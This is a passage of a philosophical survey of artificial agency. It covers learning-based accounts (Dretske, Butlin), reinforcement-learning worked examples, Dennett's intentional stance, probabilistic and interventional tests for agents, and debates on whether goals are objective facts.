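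A thermostat also has an internal state that varies with its surroundings, but an engineer connected that state to the boiler and the thermostat learned nothing. Dretske's other example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Some internal state of the plant must track the season, but evolution gave that state its effect. Dennett asked why learning should count for more than evolution or design. Butlin suggests that agents may need some independence from the information that went into their original make-up, though he admits that this does not fully justify the requirement. Another problem is that, under this requirement, a foal that walks within hours of birth would hardly count as acting.

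If Dretske's three conditions are right, many neural networks are agents. Dretske himself, though, wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial comes from learning.

### Learning from consequences

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In training, it received a photograph and gave each category a probability. A program then compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the network's connections to make the right answer more likely. Eventually some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlated with photographs of pandas and caused the answer "panda", and training had preserved this arrangement because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't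 seem to pursue anything. It has the function of classifying images, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood without being an agent.

AlexNet's training was supervised, meaning that every photograph came with the correct answer. The network's answers also had no effect on which photograph came next. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward, and its output affects what it faces next. DQN, a system from 2015, learned to play Atari video games at a human level from the pixels on the screen and the score. In such a game, a move that earns no points may be the only way to reach a position where points can be won. DQN had to learn to make such moves to do well over a whole episode, such as one complete game.

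Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of learning, and this learning is sensitive to instrumental value. An output has instrumental value if it helps to bring about something good later. A robot programmed with the quickest route through a maze makes useful turns, but it doesn't qualify because it didn't learn to make them. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't qualify either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

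The hardest case for this proposal is a mimic. Engineers could record which move DQN makes on each screen and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The mimic's moves would be as useful as DQN's, but training would correct the mimic only for differing from DQN, and would have done the same if DQN's moves had been useless. Butlin concludes that the mimic is not an agent.

If the copy is perfect, though, the two networks respond identically to every screen, including after any disturbance. Frankfurt's account depends on what happens during the movement, not on its history, so the copy would seem to control the game as well as the original does. Butlin accepts that, because of its history, even a "swampman", an exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. This is hard to believe if the swampman ducks when someone throws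 a stone at it.

Butlin's best reason for looking at training history is that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning when it produces an output, so a theory about what happens in the moment may fail to distinguish them. But they also differ in the moment, because DQN's next screen depends on its last move and it can respond to the result. We can still learn a good deal about what a system can control from how it was trained, even if the training is not part of what control is. A real mimic trained only on DQN's good games, for example, might never have encountered the positions that follow a blunder, and might not be able to recover from them.

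### What the three methods calculate

The first stage of a language model's training uses a prediction loss, a number that is high when the network predicts badly:

loss = −log *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the next token in the training text, and *p* is the probability the network gave it based on the preceding tokens. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's connections to reduce the average loss over a very large amount of text. The formula has no term for a prediction's consequences, because the training text continues in the same way whatever the network predicts.

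Consequences do enter the calculation in reinforcement learning. Imagine a robot in a hall with two doors. The left door gives it 1 coin and ends the game. The right door leads to a room with a chest, and opening the chest gives it 10 coins. DQN's method, Q-learning, is a form of model-free control. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the learner stores a value *Q*, its estimate of the total reward that will follow, and updates it after acting:

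new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × (*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*))

*R* is the reward just received, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the stored value of the best action in the new situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The part in the outer brackets is the error, or how much better the outcome was than estimated.

Suppose all the values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. On its first trip through the right door, the robot gets nothing for entering the room, so the door's value stays at 0. The robot then opens the chest, and the value of opening it rises to 5. On the second trip, the door leads to a situation worth 5, so the door's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, which is more than the left door can offer. With more trips, the right door's value approaches 9. Credit for the coins has passed back from the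 chest to the door, but the robot has stored nothing about what is behind the door.

Model-based control works forwards. The learner keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of how much reward each situation brings. Butlin describes an algorithm of this kind called R-Max, which calculates the results of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps. With *n* steps left, the value of an action is:

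*V*<sub>n</sub>(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × (*R*(*s*′) + γ max *V*<sub>n−1</sub>(*s*′, *a*′))

For each situation the action might lead to, the planner adds the reward there to the discounted value of the best next action, and weights the total by how likely that situation is. When no steps are left, the value is 0. If the robot looks one step ahead, it goes left, because the left door brings 1 coin and the right door brings none. If it looks two steps ahead, it goes right, because the right door is then worth 0.9 × 10, or 9.

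Butlin counts both learners as agents because both learn from the outcomes of their actions, but this is a lower standard than guidance. If coins become worthless after a model-free robot has finished training, it still goes for the chest, because its stored values change only when learning resumes. Devaluation tests check for this behaviour. The model-based robot can change course as soon as its table of rewards changes. Butlin notes that his account of goals is not meant to separate goal-directed behaviour in animals from habit, so a fully trained model-free learner could be an agent by his definition while its choices remain reactive. Such a learner can still adjust to where things are, as DQN does when it follows a bouncing ball using the new screen it receives after each move, but it can't adjust to a change in what they are worth without further learning.

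### Is planning ahead acting for reasons?

*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learners may reasonably be said to act for reasons when they look ahead using a model of their environment. According to Dung, Butlin argues that these systems represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on the basis of those facts. For example, the robot goes right because the door on that side leads to the chest.

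This resembles Davidson's example of the cook and the sage. The table of rewards corresponds to the cook's desire for a tastier stew, and the table of what leads to what corresponds to his belief about sage. The robot's choice depends on both tables. If it learns that someone has swapped the rooms behind the doors, it goes left, and if it learns that the chest is empty, it takes the single coin.

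The problem of the climber whose grip loosened can also arise for a planner. Suppose that calculating the value of the right door overheats a chip, which makes the robot's wheels jerk to the right. The robot's "belief" and "desire" caused the movement, but not through the step that compares the two doors. An engineer could discover this by inspecting the program. In this case, at least, the right kind of causing goes through an identifiable step, though that doesn't tell us what the right kind is in general.

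Dung thinks that Butlin has described goal-directed control but not action for reasons. Your brain calculates the likely results of small hand movements, using representations that you cannot reflect on or experience. If such calculations were enough for acting for reasons, he argues, each tiny correction might count as an intentional action. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them as a result. He leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to act for reasons.

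An agent can probably act for a reason without being able to think about it as a reason. A two-year-old who drags a chair across the kitchen to reach the biscuits has a reason for moving the chair, whether or not she can think about it that way. Dung's example of the hand is also less of a problem for the robot, because the robot's look-ahead selects what the whole robot does, while the hand calculations regulate only part of what a person does. Butlin's claim is therefore reasonable for a thin sense of acting for reasons, though it would be misleading to say that the robot deliberates as an adult can.

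Butlin's requirement that an agent must learn is less convincing for planners than for model-free learners. He excludes a planner whose model of the environment was supplied by a programmer because he thinks it has little autonomy. But someone who follows a friend's directions to the station still walks there for a reason. If two robots have the same tables and make the same calculation, it seems odd to count only the one that discovered the chest for itself as acting.

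### Predicting outcomes and checking them

Davoody Beni avoids this difficulty by treating the ability to model the outcomes of possible actions as the essential property of agency. He calls this property "super-explanatory", meaning roughly that it accounts for the other features agents typically share, as the structure of a water molecule accounts for how water behaves. His proposal would probably exclude DQN, which stores how good each move is but has no model of what the move would lead to. It would probably include the robot with a programmer's map. Butlin reaches the opposite verdict in both cases.

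Davoody Beni's condition seems more relevant to guidance than Butlin's, because a system that can predict where its behaviour will lead has a basis for changing or stopping it. But a system might do all of this modelling before it moves. A robot could plan its whole route, switch off its camera and carry out the plan. If someone carried the chest into the hall while the robot was on its way, the robot would still reach for the place where the chest had been. It would have predicted an outcome, but it would have no control over its behaviour while it acted.

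The psychologist Michael Tomasello makes such control part of his definition of agency. In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) argues that evolution could not prepare organisms for every situation they might meet, and instead produced some that work as feedback control systems. These organisms pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their actions are working. A thermostat has a set temperature and a sensor, but it does not choose between ways of warming a room. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that such psychological agency always presupposes a living organism. This is true of every agent that evolved, but Tomasello's definition describes how behaviour is organised, and showing that nothing artificial could be organised in the same way would take a further argument.

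Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, recommends that AI researchers study how agency evolved. He describes a series of increasingly complex kinds of organisation. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he names four of them, in the order they evolved: goal-directed agency in early vertebrates, intentional agency in mammals, rational agency in apes and shared agency in early humans. People coordinate shared agency through language, so language comes at the end of his series. Engineers built language agents in almost the opposite order. They began with a network that had learned from human language and then put it into a loop with feedback.

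The robots suggest that a model lets a system respond when an outcome loses its value, even before the system has experienced the loss, while monitoring lets it respond when events differ from what the model predicted. A robot that looks ahead, takes one step, checks where it is and looks ahead again can do both, and is the clearest case for guidance among these designs.

### Does reinforcement change a language model's status?

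Butlin concluded in 2022 that large language models that have had only the first stage of training are not agents. During that training, their outputs never affect their later inputs, so they cannot learn to exploit such effects. He thinks the way people use the models hides this limitation. When a model writes a paragraph, each token becomes part of its next input, so it would be useful to choose a word for the sentence it makes possible. But the training never favoured words for that reason. Butlin says that even if the network has learned to consider which words could come later, this is not agency if it does so only to predict the next word better.

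Such a model might still repair the bookshop's discount function, because people have written a lot about repairing programs. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that language models become competent by predicting human text, which often reflects how people do things, and that the surrounding software carries out what the model writes, turning prediction into control. The network is then like the DQN mimic, except that it has learned from millions of programmers. Those programmers made their edits because the edits worked, but training corrected the network only when it failed to predict them.

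Developers usually add reinforcement learning when training language models. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further using people's judgments of its responses. Whether this makes the model an agent by his definition depends on what we count as one output. If the whole answer is one output, the model receives a prompt, gives an answer and gets a reward, and then an unrelated prompt arrives, much as with the program choosing between slot machines. If each token is an output, the early tokens change what the network receives next, and training can reinforce them for what they lead to.

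Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls reinforcement learning the basis for agency in artificial systems. Sripada's example is a puzzle in which Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin, and the model must work out how many sisters Martin has. A worked answer begins by counting Julia and her two sisters as three girls. If training rewards correct final answers, it can reinforce writing this step first, because the step makes the right answer more likely. Writing the step is instrumental in Butlin's sense, though it changes only the model's own text.

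The case is clearer when a model is trained by reinforcement on whole tasks that involve using tools. Suppose developers give a model thousands of faulty programs and reward it only when every test passes. Running a test before making an edit earns no reward in itself, but it shows which output is wrong and so makes a good edit more likely. Running the test is like going through the right-hand door in the robot example. If a model runs tests because doing so led to success during training, it fully meets Butlin's condition.

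That wouldn't make everything it writes an action. Butlin says that reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as learning explains more of what they do. In the bookshop repair, reinforcement may explain why the agent runs the test, while imitation may explain how it words a comment beside the code. Reinforcement can also produce a habit. If the owner warns the agent that the test machine is broken and today's results are meaningless, an agent that runs the test anyway is responding to the usual cue rather than to the result's current value.

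A language model might do better if it could look ahead. Butlin imagined a chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to different remarks, evaluates where each would take the conversation, and chooses its remark accordingly. He thought such a system could take instrumental actions. Models that reason in writing appear to do something similar. The repair agent might write that changing the shared function would break refunds, and then create a separate function for orders. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton consider it an open question how close agents built on language models can get to genuine reasoning about what would happen. The written prediction might also have little effect on the edit, and only experiments on the model can settle whether it does.

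### Can a network guide anything after its training ends?

Butlin prefers to say that a network frozen after training can act, because its outputs still result from learning of the right kind, but sees some attraction in the view that agents must still be able to learn. On that view, a language model in ordinary use might not be able to guide anything, because its connections no longer change and it can't learn from its mistakes.

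A simpler reason to agree with him is that guidance requires adjustment during an action, and this adjustment needn't leave a lasting change. A man with severe amnesia can carry a full cup of tea across a room and correct every wobble, even if he soon forgets doing it. When the repair agent's first edit produces a total of £29, the network's connections stay the same, but the text it receives now contains the wrong total. This changes the network's activity and can change its next edit. A fixed network can therefore use new information within a task as long as the thread preserves it.

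Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, give a reason to think a frozen network is nevertheless unlike a human agent. They build on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between the dispositions of objects, such as the fragility of a vase, and the abilities of agents, such as playing chess. A vase does nothing to become fragile, but a person has to practise chess and improve through feedback, and she gets rusty if she stops playing. They argue that reinforcement learners can have abilities like an agent's, while systems that follow logical rules have only dispositions like the vase's. They think the abilities of truly intelligent artificial systems would differ enough from ours to form a third, "blended" type.

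A frozen network shows why a new category may be useful. It gained its ability to repair programs through practice, but the ability wouldn't decline if the network sat unused on a disk for ten years. In that respect, the ability is more like fragility. This matters little for control of the current repair, just as a pianist's control over tonight's sonata doesn't depend on how well she would play after a year without practice.

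It matters more when the situation is unlike anything in training. Chai and Railton argue that fixed models are no longer enough for new tasks in new environments, and point to methods that continue training a model while it works. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) propose a threshold for agents that also includes adaptability. An agent's actions and goals must always depend on its accessible history, an adaptive repertoire and its external environment. The repair agent has a history in its thread and an environment in the shop's files. Its repertoire adapts to a limited degree. It can write a small program for checking refunds and use it for the rest of the job, but the network that writes and uses the program stays the same.

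### Five dimensions of agency

Dung thinks no single property captures everything people mean by agency, so he places systems along five dimensions. The most basic is goal-directedness. A system has a minimal degree of it if it seeks or maintains certain states across many situations, and a higher degree if it selects actions by calculating the value of their outcomes. The second is autonomy, which begins with the ability to start acting without being prompted and increases as a system relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designers built in. The third is efficacy, the ability to affect the world without a person carrying out or supervising the effect. Acting on the physical world counts for more than acting in a virtual one. The fourth is long-term planning, which requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, and the fifth is acting for reasons.

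For a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and three more familiar systems, his definitions suggest roughly these profiles:

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal-directedness** | Minimal: keeps a room near one temperature | High within chess: compares where moves lead | Minimal, unless it selects answers for their effects | Higher if expected results determine its edits |
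| **Autonomy** | Switches the heating by itself but learns nothing | Learned its play, but only acts within a game | Learned a great deal, but waits for each prompt | Learned a great deal and works alone after one request |
| **Direct impact** | Warms a real room | Moves pieces on a virtual board | Gives text to a person, who may act on it | Changes files and runs programs |
| **Long-term planning** | None | Many moves ahead, within one game | Limited, mostly within one conversation | Across the many steps of a task |
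| **Acting for reasons** | No | No sign that it reflects on reasons | Discusses reasons, which may not produce its answers | Can also revise notes that affect its edits |

Dung counts one system as having more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. The coding agent scores at least as high as the chatbot on every dimension. The thermostat scores higher than the chatbot on direct impact but lower on planning, so neither has more agency overall.

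His standard for beliefs, which he adopts from a proposal by Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, also helps in assessing the coding agent's last entry. It requires a belief to be separable from any particular goal, have some internal structure and respond to new evidence. The agent's note that the discount function is in a certain file may qualify. The note would be useful whether the owner wanted to increase the discount or abolish it, and the agent can correct the note if it opens the file and finds something else. It is much less clear whether the agent can also reflect on its reasons, and whether its reflections make any difference.

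Some entries depend on how people use a system. If the owner has to approve every edit, the coding agent has less direct impact, although its network and plans may be the same. *Agency from a causal perspective* similarly says that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of users. Direct impact is therefore a poor guide to whether a system controls what it does. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have little direct impact but are still agents.

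Chai and Railton also describe agency by a profile, but they emphasise how its parts work together. They list seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring, learning from differences between expected and actual results, and doing all this more or less independently. They say that early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts. An agent asked to buy a cinema ticket may check what is showing, read reviews, consider what its user likes and make the purchase. A robot vacuum cleaner is at the low end of their scale, as is a sponge larva, which swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to attach itself.

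The connections they emphasise are easy to miss in a table of separate scores. A coding agent might represent the shop's files accurately, predict what its edits will do and record every test result. But if those results never reached the process that selects the next edit, the agent would have all the parts of guidance without guiding the repair. The scores also describe what a system can do in general. An agent that is good at planning may still make a particular edit out of habit, and we can't tell from its profile whether it has done so.

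A profile also doesn't settle whether the control belongs to the system itself, since a thermostat can score on several dimensions. *Generative models of living development* adds that genuine agency requires evidence of a first-person perspective, not just the coordination of sensing and action towards a goal. Dung leaves consciousness out, partly because it is so hard to investigate, and counts a system as an agent to some degree if it has minimal goal-directedness. A system has this if attributing a goal to it helps us to predict, understand or control its behaviour, though he thinks the patterns we pick out in this way are objective. A system without minimal goal-directedness has no agency on any of the other dimensions either. So if a useful attribution is not enough for having a goal, the thermostat loses its entire profile.

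## Is agency a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

By Dung's standard, a thermostat has a goal if thinking of it as having one helps us. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held a similar view of beliefs and desires. He thought such descriptions help because they pick out patterns that exist whether or not anyone notices them. On this view, agency need not depend on who is looking, even though a description that helps a child may be useless to an engineer.

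### Dennett's three stances

Dennett described three stances, or ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's parts. In the design stance, we ask what the system is for and assume that it works, as most of us do when we set an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires.

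There are three ways to predict a chess program's next move. An engineer could in principle predict it from the voltages in the chip, or more easily from the code. A spectator who knows nothing about either can see that the program's queen is under attack, assume that the program wants to win, and predict that it will move the queen or protect it.

Wong gives the example of Krisztina, who likes Handel and will probably buy a ticket when the opera stages *Orlando*. She might buy it online, by phone or at the box office. Physically these are very different events, but from the intentional stance they are three ways of getting what she wants. Dennett imagined a Martian scientist who could calculate everything from the physical stance. The Martian could predict every movement of Krisztina's fingers but would miss what the three events have in common.

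In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list. "Write 01 five hundred times" can replace a list of a thousand digits, but a random list has no such shortcut. "She likes Handel" can replace a long list of things Krisztina does, even if it sometimes predicts wrongly, such as when she is too ill to go to a concert. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity has a definite location that helps predict whether the chair will tip over, even though nobody would find it by taking the chair apart.

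On this view, a system is an agent if the intentional stance captures real patterns in its behaviour that the other two stances miss. Agency is then a fact about the system's behaviour as a whole, not about any part inside the system. The thermostat is a borderline case. "It wants the room at 18 degrees" predicts well, but "it switches the boiler on below 18 degrees" predicts just as well and is no more complicated.

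### Judging by behaviour and judging by architecture

Wong calls Dennett's approach behavioural because it lets us attribute agency to a system without looking inside it. Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human being in a typed conversation, is also behavioural. Investigators who take an architectural approach start with systems that clearly act, find out what enables them to do so, and look for something similar in other systems. Wong counts very different theories as architectural, including Davidson's requirement that agents have reasons, Buehler's theory of an executive system, and the view that agents must maintain themselves.

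Wong objects to the behavioural approach because people attribute agency too freely. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film attributed it to moving shapes, although the shapes controlled nothing and the film-makers had arranged every movement. Dennett's condition is stricter than a viewer's first impression, but it doesn't clearly exclude the film, since "the big shape is chasing the small one" may well be the shortest good description of what happens on the screen. Wong thinks even a strict behavioural standard leaves a deeper problem, because we would withdraw the attribution if we found nothing inside the system that could support it. For instance, if we found a human player hidden in a chess machine, we would stop crediting the machine with the moves, however well the intentional stance had predicted them.

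The architectural approach has the opposite fault, because it favours familiar designs. A physiologist who thinks that action requires a central nervous system may overlook a system with control spread across many parts. There may also be workable designs that nobody has thought of, and Wong says we would need independent reasons to rule them out. Behavioural tests can be biased in the same way. Turing's test, for example, requires a machine to talk as people do, which many possible agents could not do.

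Wong concludes that we need both kinds of evidence, and uses ChatGPT to show why. In a 2024 experiment he cites, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and actual humans to be human 67 per cent of the time. Yet researchers remained doubtful, partly because such models did badly on puzzles that require working out an abstract rule from a few examples. In people, general abilities such as conversation depend on more specific ones, so this mismatch cast doubt on the models' general ability. Later models have done much better on such puzzles, so the mismatch has shrunk. Higher scores don't remove Wong's other reason for doubt, which was that nobody understood how the architecture produces the behaviour.

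### Agents and devices as rival hypotheses

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the contrast between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. A device hypothesis describes a system by a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent hypothesis describes it by a goal and predicts that it will usually take the best available step towards that goal. The observer gives the two hypotheses equal probability at the start, watches the system, and compares how well they predicted what it did:

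odds = *P*(outputs | inputs, agent) / *P*(outputs | inputs, device)

Suppose a robot passes ten junctions in a maze and can turn left or right at each. All ten times, it takes the turning that leads to its charger. If it is trying to reach the charger and makes a mistake one time in ten, each of these choices has a probability of 0.9. If it is a device that turns at random, each has a probability of 0.5. When the choices are independent, we can multiply their probabilities:

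0.9<sup>10</sup> / 0.5<sup>10</sup> = 1.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 357

The odds are therefore about 357 to 1 that the robot is an agent, which is a probability of 99.7 per cent.

So far the agent hypothesis has only done better than a very poor alternative. Suppose the observer notices that a lamp hangs over the charger, and that the robot took the brighter corridor every time. A device that follows the light but makes a mistake one time in ten would also make each of these choices with probability 0.9. If this is the only device she considers, the odds between agent and device are even. If she thinks a device is equally likely to be one that follows the light or one that turns at random, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favor of an agent.

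Adding more devices doesn't always have this effect. She could consider 1,024 devices, one for each possible sequence of ten turns. One of them predicts the robot's path perfectly, but it starts with only 1/1,024 of the probability given to devices, and the others predict wrongly. Together they predict exactly as badly as the random device, so the odds return to 357 to 1. The light-following device is a serious alternative because it predicts well and was reasonably plausible from the start.

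Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They defined a device as something that could respond only to the square in front of it and its own last move, and an agent as something that had one of the balloons as its goal. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles, the odds favoured a device by a far larger margin. When it headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another, the device hypothesis explained the path much better than an agent with a single fixed goal did. But when the researchers allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the odds strongly favoured an agent. The verdict on the same movements changed because the observer was considering different kinds of agent.

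They accept this result and call the probability subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. They also describe an observer who considers every device a computer could simulate and treats those with shorter programs as more likely. Some of these programs calculate the best step towards a goal, so every agent also appears among the devices. Describing an agent as a device then requires only the extra length of such a program. However long the observer watches, the agent hypothesis can be at most a fixed number of times as probable as the device hypothesis.

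Describing systems with a rich enough set of devices need not eliminate agents. The device that now predicts so well contains a goal and calculates how to reach it, so if agency consists in having such a mechanism, the device is an agent. The light-following robot has no such mechanism and is a real alternative. If the lamp always hangs over the charger, more watching won't rule that alternative out, so the observer has to move the lamp and see whether the robot goes to the lamp or the charger.

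### Would it adapt if its actions had other effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build such interventions into their definition of an agent. They define it as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, where a policy is the rule that determines what the system does in each situation. They object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock may be exactly the right size to stop the water in a pipe, but it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

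Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that is after the cheese should start going left. It should also start going left if she keeps the original odds for the cheese but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose three times in four, because going left is then the best way to reach the right-hand square.

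Kenton and colleagues use further interventions to find out what such changes are for. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it wanted to reach a particular square only as a means of getting cheese. She could also use a moving floor to make the mouse's final position independent of the way it turns. If the mouse still turned towards the side where she usually puts the cheese, the cheese would be affecting its turning in some other way, perhaps through its smell. By their test, the mouse's turning counts as a decision only if the mouse stops adapting it to the cheese's usual location once turning has no effect. Their proof that the method identifies the right agents assumes that agents always choose the best policy, which real mice and people often don't.

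Much of this restates Frankfurt's idea of guidance. In his example, a driver guides a coasting car because he would brake if a child ran into the road. Similarly, the mouse is an agent because of what it would do if turning left had different results. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition for what it calls functional agency, a term it uses without making any claim about consciousness.

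The two accounts differ about when the system has to adapt. Frankfurt's driver must be able to respond while the car is rolling, whereas Kenton and colleagues also count adaptation over many trials, or even through the process that created the system. They imagine someone changing a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold, so it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They say the same of most reinforcement learners, since training adapts to a new environment but the finished network generally doesn't. A system that counts as an agent because of its training might therefore have no control over what it is doing now.

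The repair agent's network is also fixed, but the whole system can take in new information. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because we can easily tell them when their actions would have different effects. The bookshop's owner can likewise tell the repair agent that the shop now calculates discounts in another file. If the agent then edits that file instead, it has adapted without retraining. Someone might object that only the network's input has changed, not its policy.

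### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system has agency only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of choices about how to describe the system. It starts from the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, and argues that nobody can apply any of them without making such a choice. One observer may count every change in a system's output as adaptation, while another counts only a change in the rule that produces the output. Someone also has to draw the system's boundary, which may or may not include a stick in a person's hand. They also have to decide which goals to take seriously, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so.

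Kenton and colleagues had similarly accepted that their own method's results depend on which variables the investigator includes. If she records where the mouse ends up but leaves out the cheese, the method's result will be that the mouse values the right-hand square for its own sake.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. This consequence is unwelcome, but it doesn't show that Abel and colleagues are wrong. A better reply to the objection is that a fact can be relative to a frame without being up to the observer. A train moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform and is at rest relative to a seated passenger, but an observer who has chosen a frame can't choose the speed. Whether the mouse changes direction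 when the cheese moves is also a matter of fact once we specify what we are measuring.

Some frames are better than others. An investigator who leaves out the cheese will wrongly expect the mouse to keep going to the right once the cheese has moved. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing one. They leave a formal proof of their claim to later work.

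### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by observing a system's behaviour or by examining its internal states. Their definition of goal-directedness leaves open whether the system represents the goal internally.

Behavioural measures are based on how well we can predict a system by assuming that it is optimising for some goal. This requires us to specify the goal, which Rajcic and Søgaard think is much harder than it looks. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, it might want that piece, any cheese or any food. It might want to eat the cheese now, or only to claim it for later. Every extra condition produces a slightly different goal that fits what the mouse has done so far.

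The calculations also become very difficult when agents respond to one another. Suppose two mice are racing for the cheese, and the first turns away. The second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer may depend on what the first mouse expects the second to think. The number of possibilities grows exponentially, so researchers have to make simplifying assumptions, and their measurements depend on those assumptions.

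Looking inside the system raises other problems. Two systems may pursue the same goal by completely different means. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system, as when a mouse is searching for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a finding that brain activity in mice tracks progress through a task. They take this to suggest that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

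In a small experiment, researchers tested whether a network's goals could be read from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks of sorting points into two groups. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to tell from a network's connections which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that goals are not directly encoded.

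This conclusion is too strong. The experiment shows only that one way of reading a network's connections can fail. If the two groups of networks sort the points differently, something in their connections must account for the difference, even if this probe couldn't find it. Anyone could discover which task a network had learned by testing it on points from both tasks. Also, like AlexNet, a network that sorts points doesn't obviously have a goal.

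### Where evidence runs out and where facts might

Rajcic and Søgaard use examples to make a good case that behaviour underdetermines goals, meaning that more than one goal fits everything we have observed. This is a limit on our evidence, though. To show that there is no fact about which goal a system has, they would need to argue that the question would stay open even if we knew everything the system would do in any situation and everything that happens inside it.

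Most of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples don't go that far. An experimenter can replace the cheese with bread, delay the meal or move the cheese to another maze, and each change rules out some of the goals that fitted before. The race between the two mice shows that a calculation may be too long for us to carry out. Many calculations about the weather are also too long for us, but there is still a fact about whether it will rain. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves remark that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence".

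No behavioural experiment could distinguish between some rival descriptions of a system. Suppose one observer says that a mouse gives cheese a value of 1 and always picks the option with the highest value. Another says that it gives cheese a value of −1 and always picks the option with the lowest. They will predict the same behaviour in every situation. Abel and colleagues mention a more extreme example, in which a system values everything equally and any behaviour is consistent with that description.

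A realist, who thinks systems really do have goals or lack them, can say that the values 1 and −1 are two notations for the same fact, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In both descriptions, the mouse selects what leads to cheese. The hypothesis that it values everything equally is consistent with its behaviour only because it predicts no particular behaviour, such as turning left when the cheese moves.

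Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest argument that there is no fact of the matter relies on a version of Dennett's view. If having a goal only means that somebody can usefully interpret a system as having it, several interpretations may be equally good, and no deeper fact could decide between them. Dennett accepted this for rival interpretations that explained a creature's whole history equally well, though he thought such a case extremely improbable. But the argument assumes that goals are nothing more than useful interpretations, which is the point in dispute. Even someone who accepts that assumption can hold that an interpretation's predictive success is objective.

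A realist can instead say that goals are internal states that produce behaviour. Many mechanisms might make a system outcome-directed, but on Shea's distinction only some of them contain a representation of the outcome. Whether a system has such a representation, and whether changing it would change what the system does, are then matters of fact. Different systems could represent the same goal in different ways and still really have it, just as clocks can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal. If an animal's brain tracks only the animal's progress, a realist may have to describe the goal less specifically, or deny that the brain represents one.

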